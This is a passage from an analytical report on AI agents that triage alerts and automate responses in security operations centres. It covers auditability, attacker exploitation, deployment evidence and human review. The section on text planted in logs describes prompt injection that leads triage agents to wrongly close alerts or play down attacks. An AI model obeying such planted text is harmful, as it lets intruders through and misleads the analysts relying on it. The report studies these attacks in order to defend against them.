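In one example, an alert reports a spike in failed logins and web errors, and nine possible causes start with a probability of 11 percent each. A check of the traffic's sources finds nothing unusual, which leaves four likely causes at 24 percent each. A check of the web requests leaves three at 33 percent each. The settings of the administration page then show that it is open to the public without a password, and the probability of that cause rises to 97 percent. The controller stops once a cause reaches 80 percent and at least one current result supports it.

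Liu and Wang tested who should choose the searches and who should decide when to stop, running each of 24 simulated cases three times. The table shows the share of runs that ended with the right cause and a result pointing to that cause alone.

| Who searches and who stops | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model does both** | 8% | 0% | 90% |
| **Model searches, controller can stop** | 69% | 86% | 82% |
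| **Controller searches, model stops** | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| **Controller searches and can stop** | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Llama failed almost entirely because it never stopped searching. In an earlier round of tests, it requested another search in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when no permitted search was left. The small Qwen model both searched badly and failed to stop. A team that knew only that both models failed might try to improve their searches, which would not have helped Llama.

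The controller also completed 92 percent of runs without a language model. In the failed runs in the last row of the table, it reached the correct conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, which didn't count under the scoring rules. The larger Qwen model did better when it chose the stopping point because it waited for direct confirmation.

HESP adapts to what it finds, yet an auditor can check every step. Anyone with the table of probabilities can recalculate which search should come next and whether the stopping rule was met. The controller also records its prediction before each search, so nobody can adjust the prediction to fit the result.

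These results come from a small, artificial environment in which each search returned a clear label such as "many accounts failing". A real search returns log entries, which a language model would probably have to interpret. The model's reading would then affect the probabilities, so the arithmetic could be auditable and still start from a mistake. The table is another weak point. Liu and Wang filled it by counting results from practice cases from the same simulator. When they asked the language models to estimate the numbers instead, completion fell to between 7 and 38 percent.

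### Where the trade-off remains

An agent that adapts to evidence becomes hard to audit when its rule for adapting exists only inside a language model, where nobody can read it. HESP avoids this by writing the rule down, but it can only choose among the causes on its list. A new kind of attack falls under "other", for which the SOC has no past cases to count. An agent that isn't limited to a list might recognize such an attack, but the SOC would have to accept an investigation that it couldn't have specified beforehand.

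A SOC can get some of the benefits of both adaptability and auditability by running a playbook before an adaptive agent. The playbook runs its required searches and reaches a decision. An agent that chooses its own steps then investigates further, but it can only change a closure into an escalation. The SOC therefore can't miss an attack that the playbook alone would have caught, however oddly the agent behaves. An auditor can also check each closure against the written rules.

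However, it can't reduce the analysts' work. Most SOCs want an agent to close harmless alerts that their existing rules would escalate, such as the traveling employee's login. Those alerts do require a trade-off between adaptability and auditability, because the agent saves work only if the model's judgment can override the rule.

The SOC can shrink this group over time by turning recurring closures into rules. If the agent keeps closing login alerts because the user's calendar shows a trip to the country of the login and there were no attempts on other accounts from the same address, the team can test those two conditions on old cases and add them to the playbook. For alerts that fit no rule, the SOC still has to choose between paying analysts to investigate and accepting closures that it can reconstruct but not fully explain.

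## Can attackers exploit a predictable response?

The main objection to requiring predictability is that attackers may benefit from it too. An intruder who knows what a SOC's agent will do can avoid triggering its response, or can trigger it on purpose to harm the company the agent protects. It is better to keep the agent predictable to its operators and hide a few of its choices from everyone else than to make it erratic, which would solve neither problem well.

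### Avoiding the response

If an agent closes a foreign login alert whenever the employee's calendar shows a trip to that country, an intruder who can read the calendar only has to wait for a trip and log in from that country. Playbooks have the same weakness, and so does any detection rule an attacker can work out. If the SOC uses a commercial product or a publicly available model, an attacker can get access to it and test the attack first, although the test won't include the company's own asset list or past cases.

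Attackers also plan for responses they can't avoid. According to Microsoft, they create dormant accounts with high privileges in addition to the accounts they steal. Disabling one account may therefore not remove the intruder.

An inconsistent agent makes an intruder's planning harder, because the intruder can't be sure that a trick will work twice. But it also lets some careless intruders through. If an agent closes an alert in 20 percent of runs when it should always escalate, one intruder in five gets past it without any planning.

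### Provoking the response

Attackers were deliberately triggering automatic defenses long before AI agents existed. Many systems lock an account after several failed logins to prevent password guessing. An attacker who only wants to keep the owner out can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. Palo Alto Networks' *Creating an Automated Workflow for Account Lockout Resolution* lists both password guessing and users' own mistakes as causes of mass lockouts, so analysts can't infer intent from a wave of lockouts alone.

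Automatic blocking has a similar weakness. A firewall may block any address that appears to send attack traffic, but some kinds of traffic can carry a false sender address. If an attacker forges a supplier's address, the firewall cuts off the supplier. SOCs usually reduce both problems by making locks expire after a few minutes and giving the firewall a list of essential addresses that it never blocks.

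Isolating computers and disabling accounts can do more damage. In May 2026, Microsoft was previewing automatic isolation of computers in its Defender security product. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) quotes an email about it from Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute. He warned that if organizations leave such features unconfigured, "attackers can use them to delay response by disrupting accounts used by administrators." Ullrich still considers automation important, especially where security teams lack resources, but those teams are also the least likely to have time to configure it carefully.

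*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attack in which an intruder deliberately triggers high-confidence detections so that the defensive system locks out the company's own staff. According to CSO Online, Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and simulated an intruder working by hand under several of their accounts. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

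The software correctly detected an attack, but it caused harm through how many accounts it disabled and which ones. Microsoft continuously reviews its detectors to keep false positives low, but fewer false alarms would not have prevented this harm. One student ran this test on a very small network, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same to a large company.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave the feature on because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker, and it notes that security teams can reverse any action and exclude selected accounts. But a team can reverse an action only if someone can still log in. The automatic response will never stop an excluded account, which makes that account more valuable to steal, and Microsoft's documentation recommends against exclusions because they weaken the response. These gaps strengthen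 the case for requiring a person's approval before an agent disables an administrator's account.

An hourly cap on isolations limits the damage an attacker can do by provoking them. However, an attacker could use up the cap with decoys before starting the real attack, so any escalation after the cap is reached has to go to an analyst immediately.

Making the response uncertain doesn't help much either, because an attacker who wants disruption can keep trying. If each provocation has a 30 percent chance of causing an isolation, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of causing at least one.

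### Why security games favor random defenses

Randomness is useful when a defender can't watch everything at once. Researchers study this problem with security games, in which a defender with limited resources chooses which targets to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. In the most common version, a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it before responding. In 2007, the Los Angeles airport police began using software based on these games to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. *Security Games Applied to Real-World* (Jain, An and Tambe, 2012) describes this system and similar ones for US air marshals and the Coast Guard, and notes that people are bad at making unpredictable schedules. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists cybersecurity and auditing among the later applications.

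Jain and colleagues give an example with two targets. Suppose these are two servers, A and B, and the SOC can watch only one of them closely each night. The payoffs depend on which server the attacker chooses and whether the SOC is watching it:

| Server attacked | SOC's payoff if watching it | SOC's payoff if not | Attacker's payoff if the SOC is watching it | Attacker's payoff if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
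| **A** | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

If the SOC always watches A, the attacker chooses B and the SOC gets −10. If it always watches B, the attacker chooses A and the SOC gets 0, the best result of any fixed choice.

Now suppose the SOC watches A with probability c and B the rest of the time. The attacker's expected payoffs are

- for attacking A: (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c
- for attacking B: c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

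The attacker's expected payoffs from A and B are equal when c, the share of nights the SOC watches A, is one half. Just below that, the attacker prefers A, and the SOC's expected payoff is 10c, or almost 5. Just above it, the attacker prefers B, and the SOC's expected payoff is −10c, or slightly worse than −5. The equilibrium is c = 1/2, with a payoff of 5 for the SOC, under the usual convention that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender. A real SOC shouldn't rely on that convention. It could instead watch A on 45 percent of nights, so that the attacker prefers A and the SOC's expected payoff is 4.5.

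Randomizing helps the SOC even if the attacker knows the 45 percent figure, as long as the attacker doesn't know which server the SOC is watching tonight. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that if the attacker could see each of the defender's choices before acting, randomizing would do no better than the best fixed defense.

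A SOC may not know whether an attacker has learned its odds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) shows that in a broad class of security games it doesn't need to know, because the best strategy against an attacker who has observed the odds is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. This result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as network intruders often do, so it offers a SOC only limited reassurance.

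An agent's accidental inconsistency is a bad substitute for deliberate randomness. In this example, if the agent happened to watch A on 55 percent of nights, the attacker would switch to B and the SOC's expected payoff would be −5.5, which is worse than always watching B. Randomizing helps only if the SOC chooses the odds and makes sure the agent follows them.

### What only the operator knows

The operator can know the agent's policy, its limits and the odds of every random choice without the attacker knowing the outcome of any particular one. Similarly, cryptographers often publish an encryption method and rely on the key staying secret.

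A SOC could give a random 10 percent of closed alerts a second, deeper investigation. An intruder whose activity leads to five wrongly closed alerts would have a 41 percent chance of facing at least one such investigation. If the SOC instead reviewed only closures that involved servers, an intruder who knew the rule could stay on laptops and face none. The SOC can also raise the odds of selection for alerts where a mistake would do more harm.

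Ordinary software should make the random choice, not the language model. The software could combine a secret key with each alert's identification number, turn the result into a number between 0 and 1, and order a review if the number is below 0.1. An auditor can use the key to recalculate every choice and check that nobody skipped a review. Attackers can't tell which alerts the SOC will review unless they have the key, so it has to be on a system that the agent can't read. An intruder might get the agent to reveal anything it can read.

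Responses are harder to hide than investigations. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that the usual argument for committing to fixed odds and choosing at random depends on the attacker watching the defender over time. An intruder can see that a laptop has lost its connection, but usually can't see whether an analyst has reviewed a closed alert. The SOC should therefore assume that attackers will learn how it responds, and concentrate on hiding what it is investigating.

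### Text planted in the logs

An agent that adapts freely to what it reads is also at risk of prompt injection. Some log fields contain text chosen by whoever sent the traffic, so an attacker can write something there that a language model may treat as an instruction. A playbook that only compares a field with a stored value is not vulnerable to this.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defense. They used synthetic logs and GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The attacks succeeded 26.6 percent of the time on average with the weakest defense and 11.8 percent with the strongest. Some kinds almost never worked, so an attacker who knew which kind to use would succeed more often than these averages.

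Summaries were the most vulnerable output. With the strongest defense, attacks on summaries succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for classifying events and 8 percent for recommending a response. Many of the manipulated summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the event harmless. A SOC that checked only the agent's final label would miss these.

The model in that test could only give advice, but *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models from seven providers as agents that read cloud logs and could run commands. It found that filters meant to catch planted text before the model reads it, including those of three large cloud providers, failed on text in logs. According to the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a manipulated agent acts under its own trusted identity, so its actions can look legitimate in the audit log.

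A permission check limits what an attacker can do with planted text, but a triage agent needs permission to close alerts, and a wrong closure may be all an intruder wants. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a verdict of harmless. A SOC could also have software reject a closure unless at least one of those fields comes from a source the suspected intruder couldn't have written to. For the 3 a.m. login, the company's travel bookings would be better evidence than the employee's calendar, because an intruder with access to the account could add a trip to the calendar.

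An agent that can only add escalations to a playbook's decisions avoids this problem. An attacker could still use planted text to flood analysts with unnecessary escalations, so the SOC needs to watch for sudden increases in them.

To measure the risk, a tester can rerun attack alerts with and without planted text and compare how often the agent closes them. The test has to use the actual model rather than a simulation. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and its predicted success rates were off by 22 to 30 percentage points on average, depending on the task.

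### What to fix, vary and keep secret

| Part of the agent's behavior | How it should behave | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted actions, approvals and caps** | Fixed, and enforced by separate software | Nothing that safety depends on |
| **Evidence required to close an alert** | Fixed, with some of it from sources an intruder can't write to | Exact thresholds, where possible |
| **Choice of target for a response** | Always the same for the same evidence | The list of decoy machines and accounts |
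| **Extra searches, their order and the wording of notes** | Free to vary | Nothing in particular |
| **Second investigations and searches for hidden intruders** | Random, with odds set by the SOC and every choice logged | The key and upcoming choices |

Keeping thresholds secret only delays attackers, since they can test a defense repeatedly and employees who know the thresholds change jobs. The SOC should check that its limits still hold if an attacker has read the whole policy. It could give a tester everything except the key and ask them to try to get the alert for a real attack closed or an administrator locked out.

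The response to a confirmed intrusion should stay fixed even though attackers will probably learn it. An intruder gains something from knowing that the SOC will isolate a compromised laptop, but can do little once it is isolated. Varying the response would mostly make work harder for the help desk and the duty manager during an attack.

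## What have deployments of AI triage and automated response shown?

In live use, software has closed most of a SOC's alerts with few known misses, and has disconnected an infected computer from the network in about two minutes. But the best evidence on closing alerts comes from a statistical model that learns from analysts and is much simpler than an agent. Companies have mostly measured their own products. Elastic, whose agents advise analysts on live alerts, hasn't reported how often rerunning them on the same alert would change the verdict.

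### How many SOCs use AI?

The latest adoption figures come from a survey by Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI agents to SOCs. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39 percent of respondents use AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and the same share use it for autonomous investigations. Such an investigation may end in a recommendation, so the survey doesn't show how many SOCs let AI close alerts or isolate computers. Dropzone has an interest in making adoption look normal, but a senior figure there also warned that many teams still struggle to strike the right balance with the technology.

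The survey also found that SOCs never investigate 55 percent of their alerts, and that only 2 percent of organizations fully investigate every one. This is a good argument for using imperfect agents, because an agent that catches half of the attacks among alerts nobody would have read is an improvement. The argument is weaker for alerts that analysts do read, because the agent could miss attacks that a person would have caught. The skipped alerts are also probably the ones SOCs consider least serious.

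### Three agents in Elastic's own SOC

Elastic uses its agents on alerts from its own laptops, servers and cloud systems. The agents only advise, and an analyst closes each case. At first the agents had little more than the alert, and their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60 percent of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. Elastic then gave the same model more context, and agreement rose to 92 percent.

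The agents now work within a fixed workflow. Before they start, ordinary software runs the lookups that are the same every time, which is faster and cheaper than having an agent run them. It collects:

- the investigation guide for the detection rule, which Elastic's engineers write when they create the rule
- staff records, including whether the user joined in the last 90 days, is leaving in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk group such as the help desk
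- closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days, with the analysts' verdicts and reasons

Three agents then run in order. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the past cases. The Investigation Agent follows the guide, searches the logs, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The Summarizer turns the results into a short note for the analyst. If a rule has no guide, the Investigation Agent follows a general procedure instead.

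Only the Investigation Agent has tools. The Pattern Finder still reads details of the current event and comments on old cases, and text planted there could distort its conclusions, which the Investigation Agent then uses. Elastic's claim that this restriction keeps injected text from overriding the Pattern Finder's behavior is therefore too strong.

Elastic says the guides make the AI triage each type of alert "the same way every time". That is plausible, since agents in Yagubyan's tests varied more when their instructions were vague, but Elastic hasn't published repeat runs that test the claim. It could produce them with little new engineering, because it already reruns the whole workflow whenever a new alert joins a case that no analyst has taken, and replaces the summary if the verdict or important evidence has changed. Repeating some of these runs without the new alert would show how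 often the verdict changes when the alerts stay the same.

### What 92 percent agreement measures

Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the analyst's reason for closing the case, but the analyst can see the verdict before choosing that reason. After improving the agents, Elastic added a button to its Slack messages labeled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closing notes and closes it. The click presumably counts as agreement even if the analyst didn't review the evidence.

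Accepting verdicts without checking them could greatly inflate the agreement rate. Suppose the agents were still right only 60 percent of the time, and analysts checked 20 percent of cases properly and accepted the verdict on the rest. Agreement would be 0.2 × 60% + 80% = 92%. This is an extreme case, because the extra context almost certainly improved the verdicts, and some of the rise may have come before the button existed. However, the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from better verdicts. The original 60 percent may be more trustworthy, because analysts who ignored the summaries were reaching their own conclusions.

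Agreement also depends on how many alerts are harmless. Elastic illustrates the value of past cases with a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that closed every alert from that rule would be right 96 percent of the time. Elastic gives a single percentage for all cases and no separate figure for missed attacks.

The past cases also create a problem because Elastic instructs the Pattern Finder to treat the analysts' verdicts as "the truth". If an analyst accepts a wrong closure of an intruder's login, that case counts for the next 30 days as evidence that similar logins are harmless. Most corrections are also likely to concern false alarms, which analysts notice and can explain. In an example from Elastic, the Pattern Finder learned from old cases that it had been rating a type of alert too seriously. If the agent calls an attack harmless and the analyst agrees,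 nobody writes a correction. Over time, this feedback could make the agent less likely to escalate alerts that it should.

Elastic could test for both problems by hiding the verdict on a random sample of cases until the analyst has decided. It could also leave one-click closures out of the history the agents read.

### Sixty alerts in a master's thesis

In his thesis *WARDEN* at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, Zane (2026) describes an agent he built for his employer's SOC and tested on 60 real alerts in May and June 2026. WARDEN can recommend isolating a computer, but people make every operational decision.

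WARDEN first compares an alert with a list of known false positives, which takes about a tenth of a second and needs no language model. If nothing on the list clearly matches, an agent investigates. It starts with a score of about 50, raises it for evidence of an attack, and lowers it for signs that the activity is harmless. WARDEN treats a score above 70 as a real attack and a score below 30 as a false positive, and sends anything in between to a person. A second agent, the challenger, reviews severe or uncertain cases.

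The list closed nine of the 60 alerts. Of the other 51, the agent called eight real attacks and 11 false positives, and sent 32 to a person. Analysts rated 54 of the 60 analyses as OK, five as partly OK and one as wrong. Zane reports this, fairly, as a 90 percent satisfaction rate. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an analyst could approve of a sensible investigation that left the decision open, as most of the investigations did. Excluding the nine alerts the list closed, the rate is 45 out of 51, or 88 percent.

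It is also unclear how hard the alerts were. Analysts chose which ones to submit, and the thesis describes their choices as known, simple cases in one place and as the most ambiguous ones in another. Even if the 60 alerts were a random sample, one wrong analysis would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 8 percent.

The thesis reports no reruns, but the challenger's reviews suggest they would be useful. The challenger changed the score in only four of its 35 reviews, by 10 to 15 points, and never changed the verdict. One score rose from 32 to 45, and another fell from 40 to 30, the edge of the false-positive range. If scores moved this much between runs, an alert like either of these could go to a person on one run and be classified as a false positive on the next.

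Zane plans to let a later version of the agent isolate computers when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The test provides almost no basis for choosing that threshold, because the agent identified only eight attacks.

### How Sophos checks its automatic closures

The security company Sophos, which monitors other organizations' networks, has gone further and lets software close alerts before any analyst sees them. Its system, described in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. The prediction is based mainly on how often analysts have investigated similar alerts, both for the same customer and across all customers, over short and long periods. If the predicted probability is low enough, AACT closes the alert. It uses a large set of decision trees rather than a language model and doesn't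 choose its own searches, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them. Its false negative rate was 1.36 percent, which by the usual definition means it closed 1.36 percent of the alerts that needed investigation.

Sophos can estimate this rate because it sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. The sample overrepresents rare categories of alert so that common ones don't crowd them out. Sophos also removes AACT's own closures from the data it uses to train later versions, which keeps the system from learning from its own predictions. AACT normally shows analysts a threat score, and a low score could influence their review of the sampled alerts unless Sophos hides it. Even so, this check is much better than counting how often analysts accept a verdict.

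In a separate set of 1.2 million Sophos alerts, analysts put about 13 percent into an investigation. If the same share applied to the live alerts, AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of them. Turcotte and colleagues put the errors at fewer than one per customer per week. They found that nearly all the attacks behind these errors set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Sophos knows of two security events that AACT missed completely.

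Both misses began with alerts that analysts had labeled incorrectly. AACT picks up analysts' decisions within five minutes, so a wrong label can affect later alerts before anyone corrects it. The researchers suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels that several analysts agree on.

This speed also affects predictability. AACT should give the same alert the same score if the history behind it hasn't changed. But it might close an alert in the morning and send an identical one to an analyst in the afternoon, because a colleague investigated similar alerts in between. The screen lists the factors that contributed most to the score, so the analyst can at least see why. Unlike an agent's written explanation, these factors come from the calculation that produced the decision.

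The 1.36 percent depends on a threshold that Sophos chooses, and closing more alerts means missing more attacks. On public data from simulated attacks, with a different threshold, AACT missed 9 percent of attack alerts. A simple rule based on how often each type of alert had been malicious missed 12 percent while removing the same share of alerts. The simulated data is much less varied than Sophos's own, but a SOC should try a rule like this before it buys anything more complicated.

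Few studies of systems that learn from analysts report results from live use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists AACT as a real deployment. It describes another adaptive system, L2DHF, as tested only on benchmark data with simulated feedback, and notes that L2DHF's reported gains are hard to compare because the baselines are undisclosed.

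Researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University built *REFINE* (2026), a system for language-model agents that stores analysts' expertise as a written skill. The skill covers how to judge an alert, what evidence to collect and how to use the tools. When analysts' decisions diverge from the skill, the system uses the differences to update it. The team evaluated REFINE on four kinds of alert in a real industrial SOC. A written skill is easier to audit than a collection of past cases, but each revision changes the agent's instructions, so a SOC would have to rerun its regression set.

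### What triggers Microsoft's automatic response

Microsoft Defender acts on live systems without waiting for approval. Its automatic attack disruption combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. If it is confident enough that an attack is under way, it identifies the computers and accounts the attacker is using and restricts them. Microsoft describes a mixture of models behind these decisions, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. They choose from a short list of actions:

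| Action | What Defender does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Contain device** | Other computers with Defender block traffic to and from the device | Traffic with computers that don't have Defender |
| **Isolate device** (preview since May 2026) | The device itself blocks most of its network traffic | Its connection to required security services |
| **Disable user** | Suspends the account | Any other accounts the attacker has |
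| **Contain user** | Computers with Defender restrict what the account can do on them | The account itself, which stays enabled in the company directory |

By the definition used here, Defender is fairly predictable in what it will and won't do. For example, automatic isolation applies only to workstations, and critical machines such as domain controllers get a milder restriction that blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic. Defender is less predictable in when it will act, because attack disruption depends on how Microsoft's models judge the whole incident, rather than on a condition the SOC writes, as in a playbook, and Microsoft keeps improving those models.

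Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, to show why speed matters. A user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to download more code. Defender decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds after detecting the attack and completed the isolation 26 seconds later. Nobody in the SOC had to do anything, and Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. Getting a manager's approval would probably have taken longer than the whole response.

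The 128 seconds are counted from the first serious alert, which came after the attack began. In Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file some time before 9:22, and the downloaded code was already running when Defender detected it. Microsoft also chose to publish this case as a success story, so it shows what the system can do but not how often it succeeds.

### What 99 percent precision leaves out

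Microsoft's main published error figure is a confidence level of at least 99 percent for containment actions. It defines this as detector precision, the share of detections that are correct, based on production data. At most one in 100 detections should therefore be a false alarm. Microsoft first tests new detectors in audit mode, which records what they would have done, and then releases them gradually.

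Precision doesn't account for missed attacks. A detector that acted on only five attacks out of 100 would have perfect precision if it never raised a false alarm. Precision also doesn't measure whether the response was proportionate. The detection in Enriquez's test would presumably count as correct, even though Defender then disabled all 18 accounts.

The figure is also an average over many customers. At a company that nobody is attacking, every automatic action is a false alarm, however good the average is. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a security blog commentary, similarly argues that Microsoft can't guarantee a false-alarm rate for a particular customer because the rate depends on what is normal in each network. It adds that Microsoft hasn't published an overall rate for the feature either. A SOC therefore has to count its own false alarms and record how long each one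 kept someone from working.

### Excluding systems and undoing actions

Customers can exclude accounts, device groups and network addresses from automatic disruption. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five automation levels for device groups, from full automation to none. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption can still act without approval on devices at the "semi" levels, even though the most cautious of these is labeled "require approval for all folders". To prevent that, an administrator has to choose "no automated response". A SOC that based its predictability requirement on the names of the settings would wrongly expect "require approval for all folders" to block every unapproved action.

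Customers have to open a support case with Microsoft to turn off attack disruption completely. They then still receive the related alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action. This is close to shadow mode and would be a sensible way to compare Defender's assessments with the analysts' before relying on Defender.

Reversing an action usually takes one click in the Defender console. Automatic isolation also ends by itself after a set period, and staff can end it sooner, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. This keeps an employee's device from staying isolated indefinitely if nobody reviews the case, but the SOC has to make sure the attacker is gone before then.

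Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes several situations in which isolation doesn't go as planned:

- A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN (an encrypted connection to the company network) loses contact with Defender's cloud service once it is isolated.
- Computers that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation.
- If a computer is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. An employee could return from a long weekend and lose the connection over an alert that an analyst has already resolved.
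- Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines with Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off all of them. Automatic isolation doesn't apply to servers, but an agent with access to the manual command could cause this.

For isolated Windows computers that stop responding, Microsoft offers a script that forces their release from isolation. Each script works on only one device and expires after three days. A SOC that promises to reverse an isolation within ten minutes should test the reversal on a remote laptop with the VPN running, since an office desktop may recover without trouble.

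Other software can also undo a response by accident. Microsoft warns that some companies regularly run a program to check that all current employees have active accounts, and that this program could reactivate an account Defender disabled during an attack. The same would happen to an account disabled by an AI agent, so the agent should check the directory again later instead of relying on the first confirmation.

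### When automated protection misfires

On January 13, 2023, Microsoft Defender began deleting harmless Windows shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the desktop or start menu. Microsoft's account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), attributes the deletions to an update that caused a rule against malicious Office macros to match ordinary files. The problem affected customers who had installed certain versions of the update and set the rule to block, while those who ran the rule in audit mode lost no files.

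Microsoft soon released a corrected update but told customers that the update would not restore the deleted shortcuts. Customers had to follow separate instructions to recreate them.

In a similar error, an update on April 30, 2026, caused Defender to wrongly flag two DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses root certificates to check whether websites and programs can be trusted. Defender automatically quarantined the two certificates, which put secure connections and software checks at risk, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, an advisory from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team.

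*Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) describes IT teams trying to work out whether they faced a real compromise or a broken detection. A compromise was plausible because DigiCert code-signing certificates had been misissued in a separate incident that month. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, assured customers on DigiCert's behalf that the certificates were safe. Recovery was easier than in 2023 because a corrected update was expected to restore the missing certificates automatically.

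Both misfires came from ordinary detection updates, not AI agents. The software probably behaved very consistently, making the same mistake wherever the conditions were met. As in the CrowdStrike outage, each error reached many customers at once, which is why it became public. An agent that isolates the wrong server at one company would do less damage overall, but outsiders might never hear about it. A lack of news about such mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

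### Figures that are still missing

| System | Missed attacks | False alarms | Agreement between reruns | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elastic's agents** | Not published | Not published separately | Not published | Elastic's analysts, who could see the verdict |
| **WARDEN** | Not published | Not published separately | Not published | Analysts who could see the verdict |
| **AACT** | 1.36% | About one in five alerts marked for investigation, in an offline test | Less important, because the same inputs give the same score | Sophos's analysts, on a sample of closures |
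| **Microsoft Defender** | Not published | At most 1% of detections | Not published | Microsoft |

None of these systems has a published evaluation by an outside party. None has a published comparison of its decisions before and after a model update either, so the evidence doesn't show whether an agent that works well today will still work well after its provider retires the model. Elastic's improvement doesn't help answer this, because the model stayed the same.

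A company could take 100 closed alerts, run its agent ten times on the saved evidence for each, and publish the number of alerts on which the decision changed. For WARDEN, ten reruns of all 51 investigations would take about 39 hours, even if run one at a time. Companies may have good reasons to withhold other figures, since a list of the attacks a product misses would help attackers and customers' logs are confidential, but publishing rerun results would do neither kind of harm.

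## Do human reviewers make up for an inconsistent agent?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but analysts who have seen the agent's verdict catch far fewer of the attacks it missed than analysts who haven't. Human approval is the usual safeguard when nobody can guarantee what an agent will do, so a SOC should test its reviewers as well as its agent.

### The trial behind "three times as many"

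In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an October article on a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) reported that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as those working unaided. The figure probably comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), where the ratio was 2.7. Bono works for Microsoft, which ran the trial and sells the agent.

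Microsoft recruited 167 outside analysts and gave each of them 25 emails that its employees had reported as suspicious. Five of the 25 were malicious. Fifty-two analysts worked without AI. Another 56 saw the AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI had chosen it. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue by marking one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious.

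| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong decisions by analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong decisions by unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | Right | 12% | 18% |
| **Malicious** | Wrong | 46% | 17% |
| **Harmless** | Right | 14% | 35% |
| **Harmless** | Wrong | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed almost three times as many attacks as unaided analysts, but only among emails the agent had wrongly called harmless. The miss rates imply that both groups missed about 0.9 of the five malicious emails on average, and analysts who saw the verdicts raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The verdicts therefore didn't increase the total number of missed attacks, but they made analysts more likely to miss the same attacks as the agent, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard. If an agent wrongly clears 100 malicious emails, unaided analysts would catch about 83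 and analysts who saw the verdicts about 54.

The estimate is imprecise because each analyst saw only one planted miss. The percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the difference, since analysts with AI help saw the planted miss among a long run of harmless emails. Results from the group that had the same order without the verdicts could settle this, but Bono doesn't report how that group did on the planted miss.

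Agreeing with the agent was also fairly reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95 percent correct, which was true of their queue. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, so calling an email malicious scored better on average only if the chance that it was malicious was above 20 percent. An analyst who started from a 5 percent chance needed strong evidence to overrule the agent.

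Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts would mostly agree with the agent. But if the agent misses one malicious email in five, as the trial assumed, having analysts read the closed emails would raise the share caught from about 70 to 81 percent.

### When AI help improved the work

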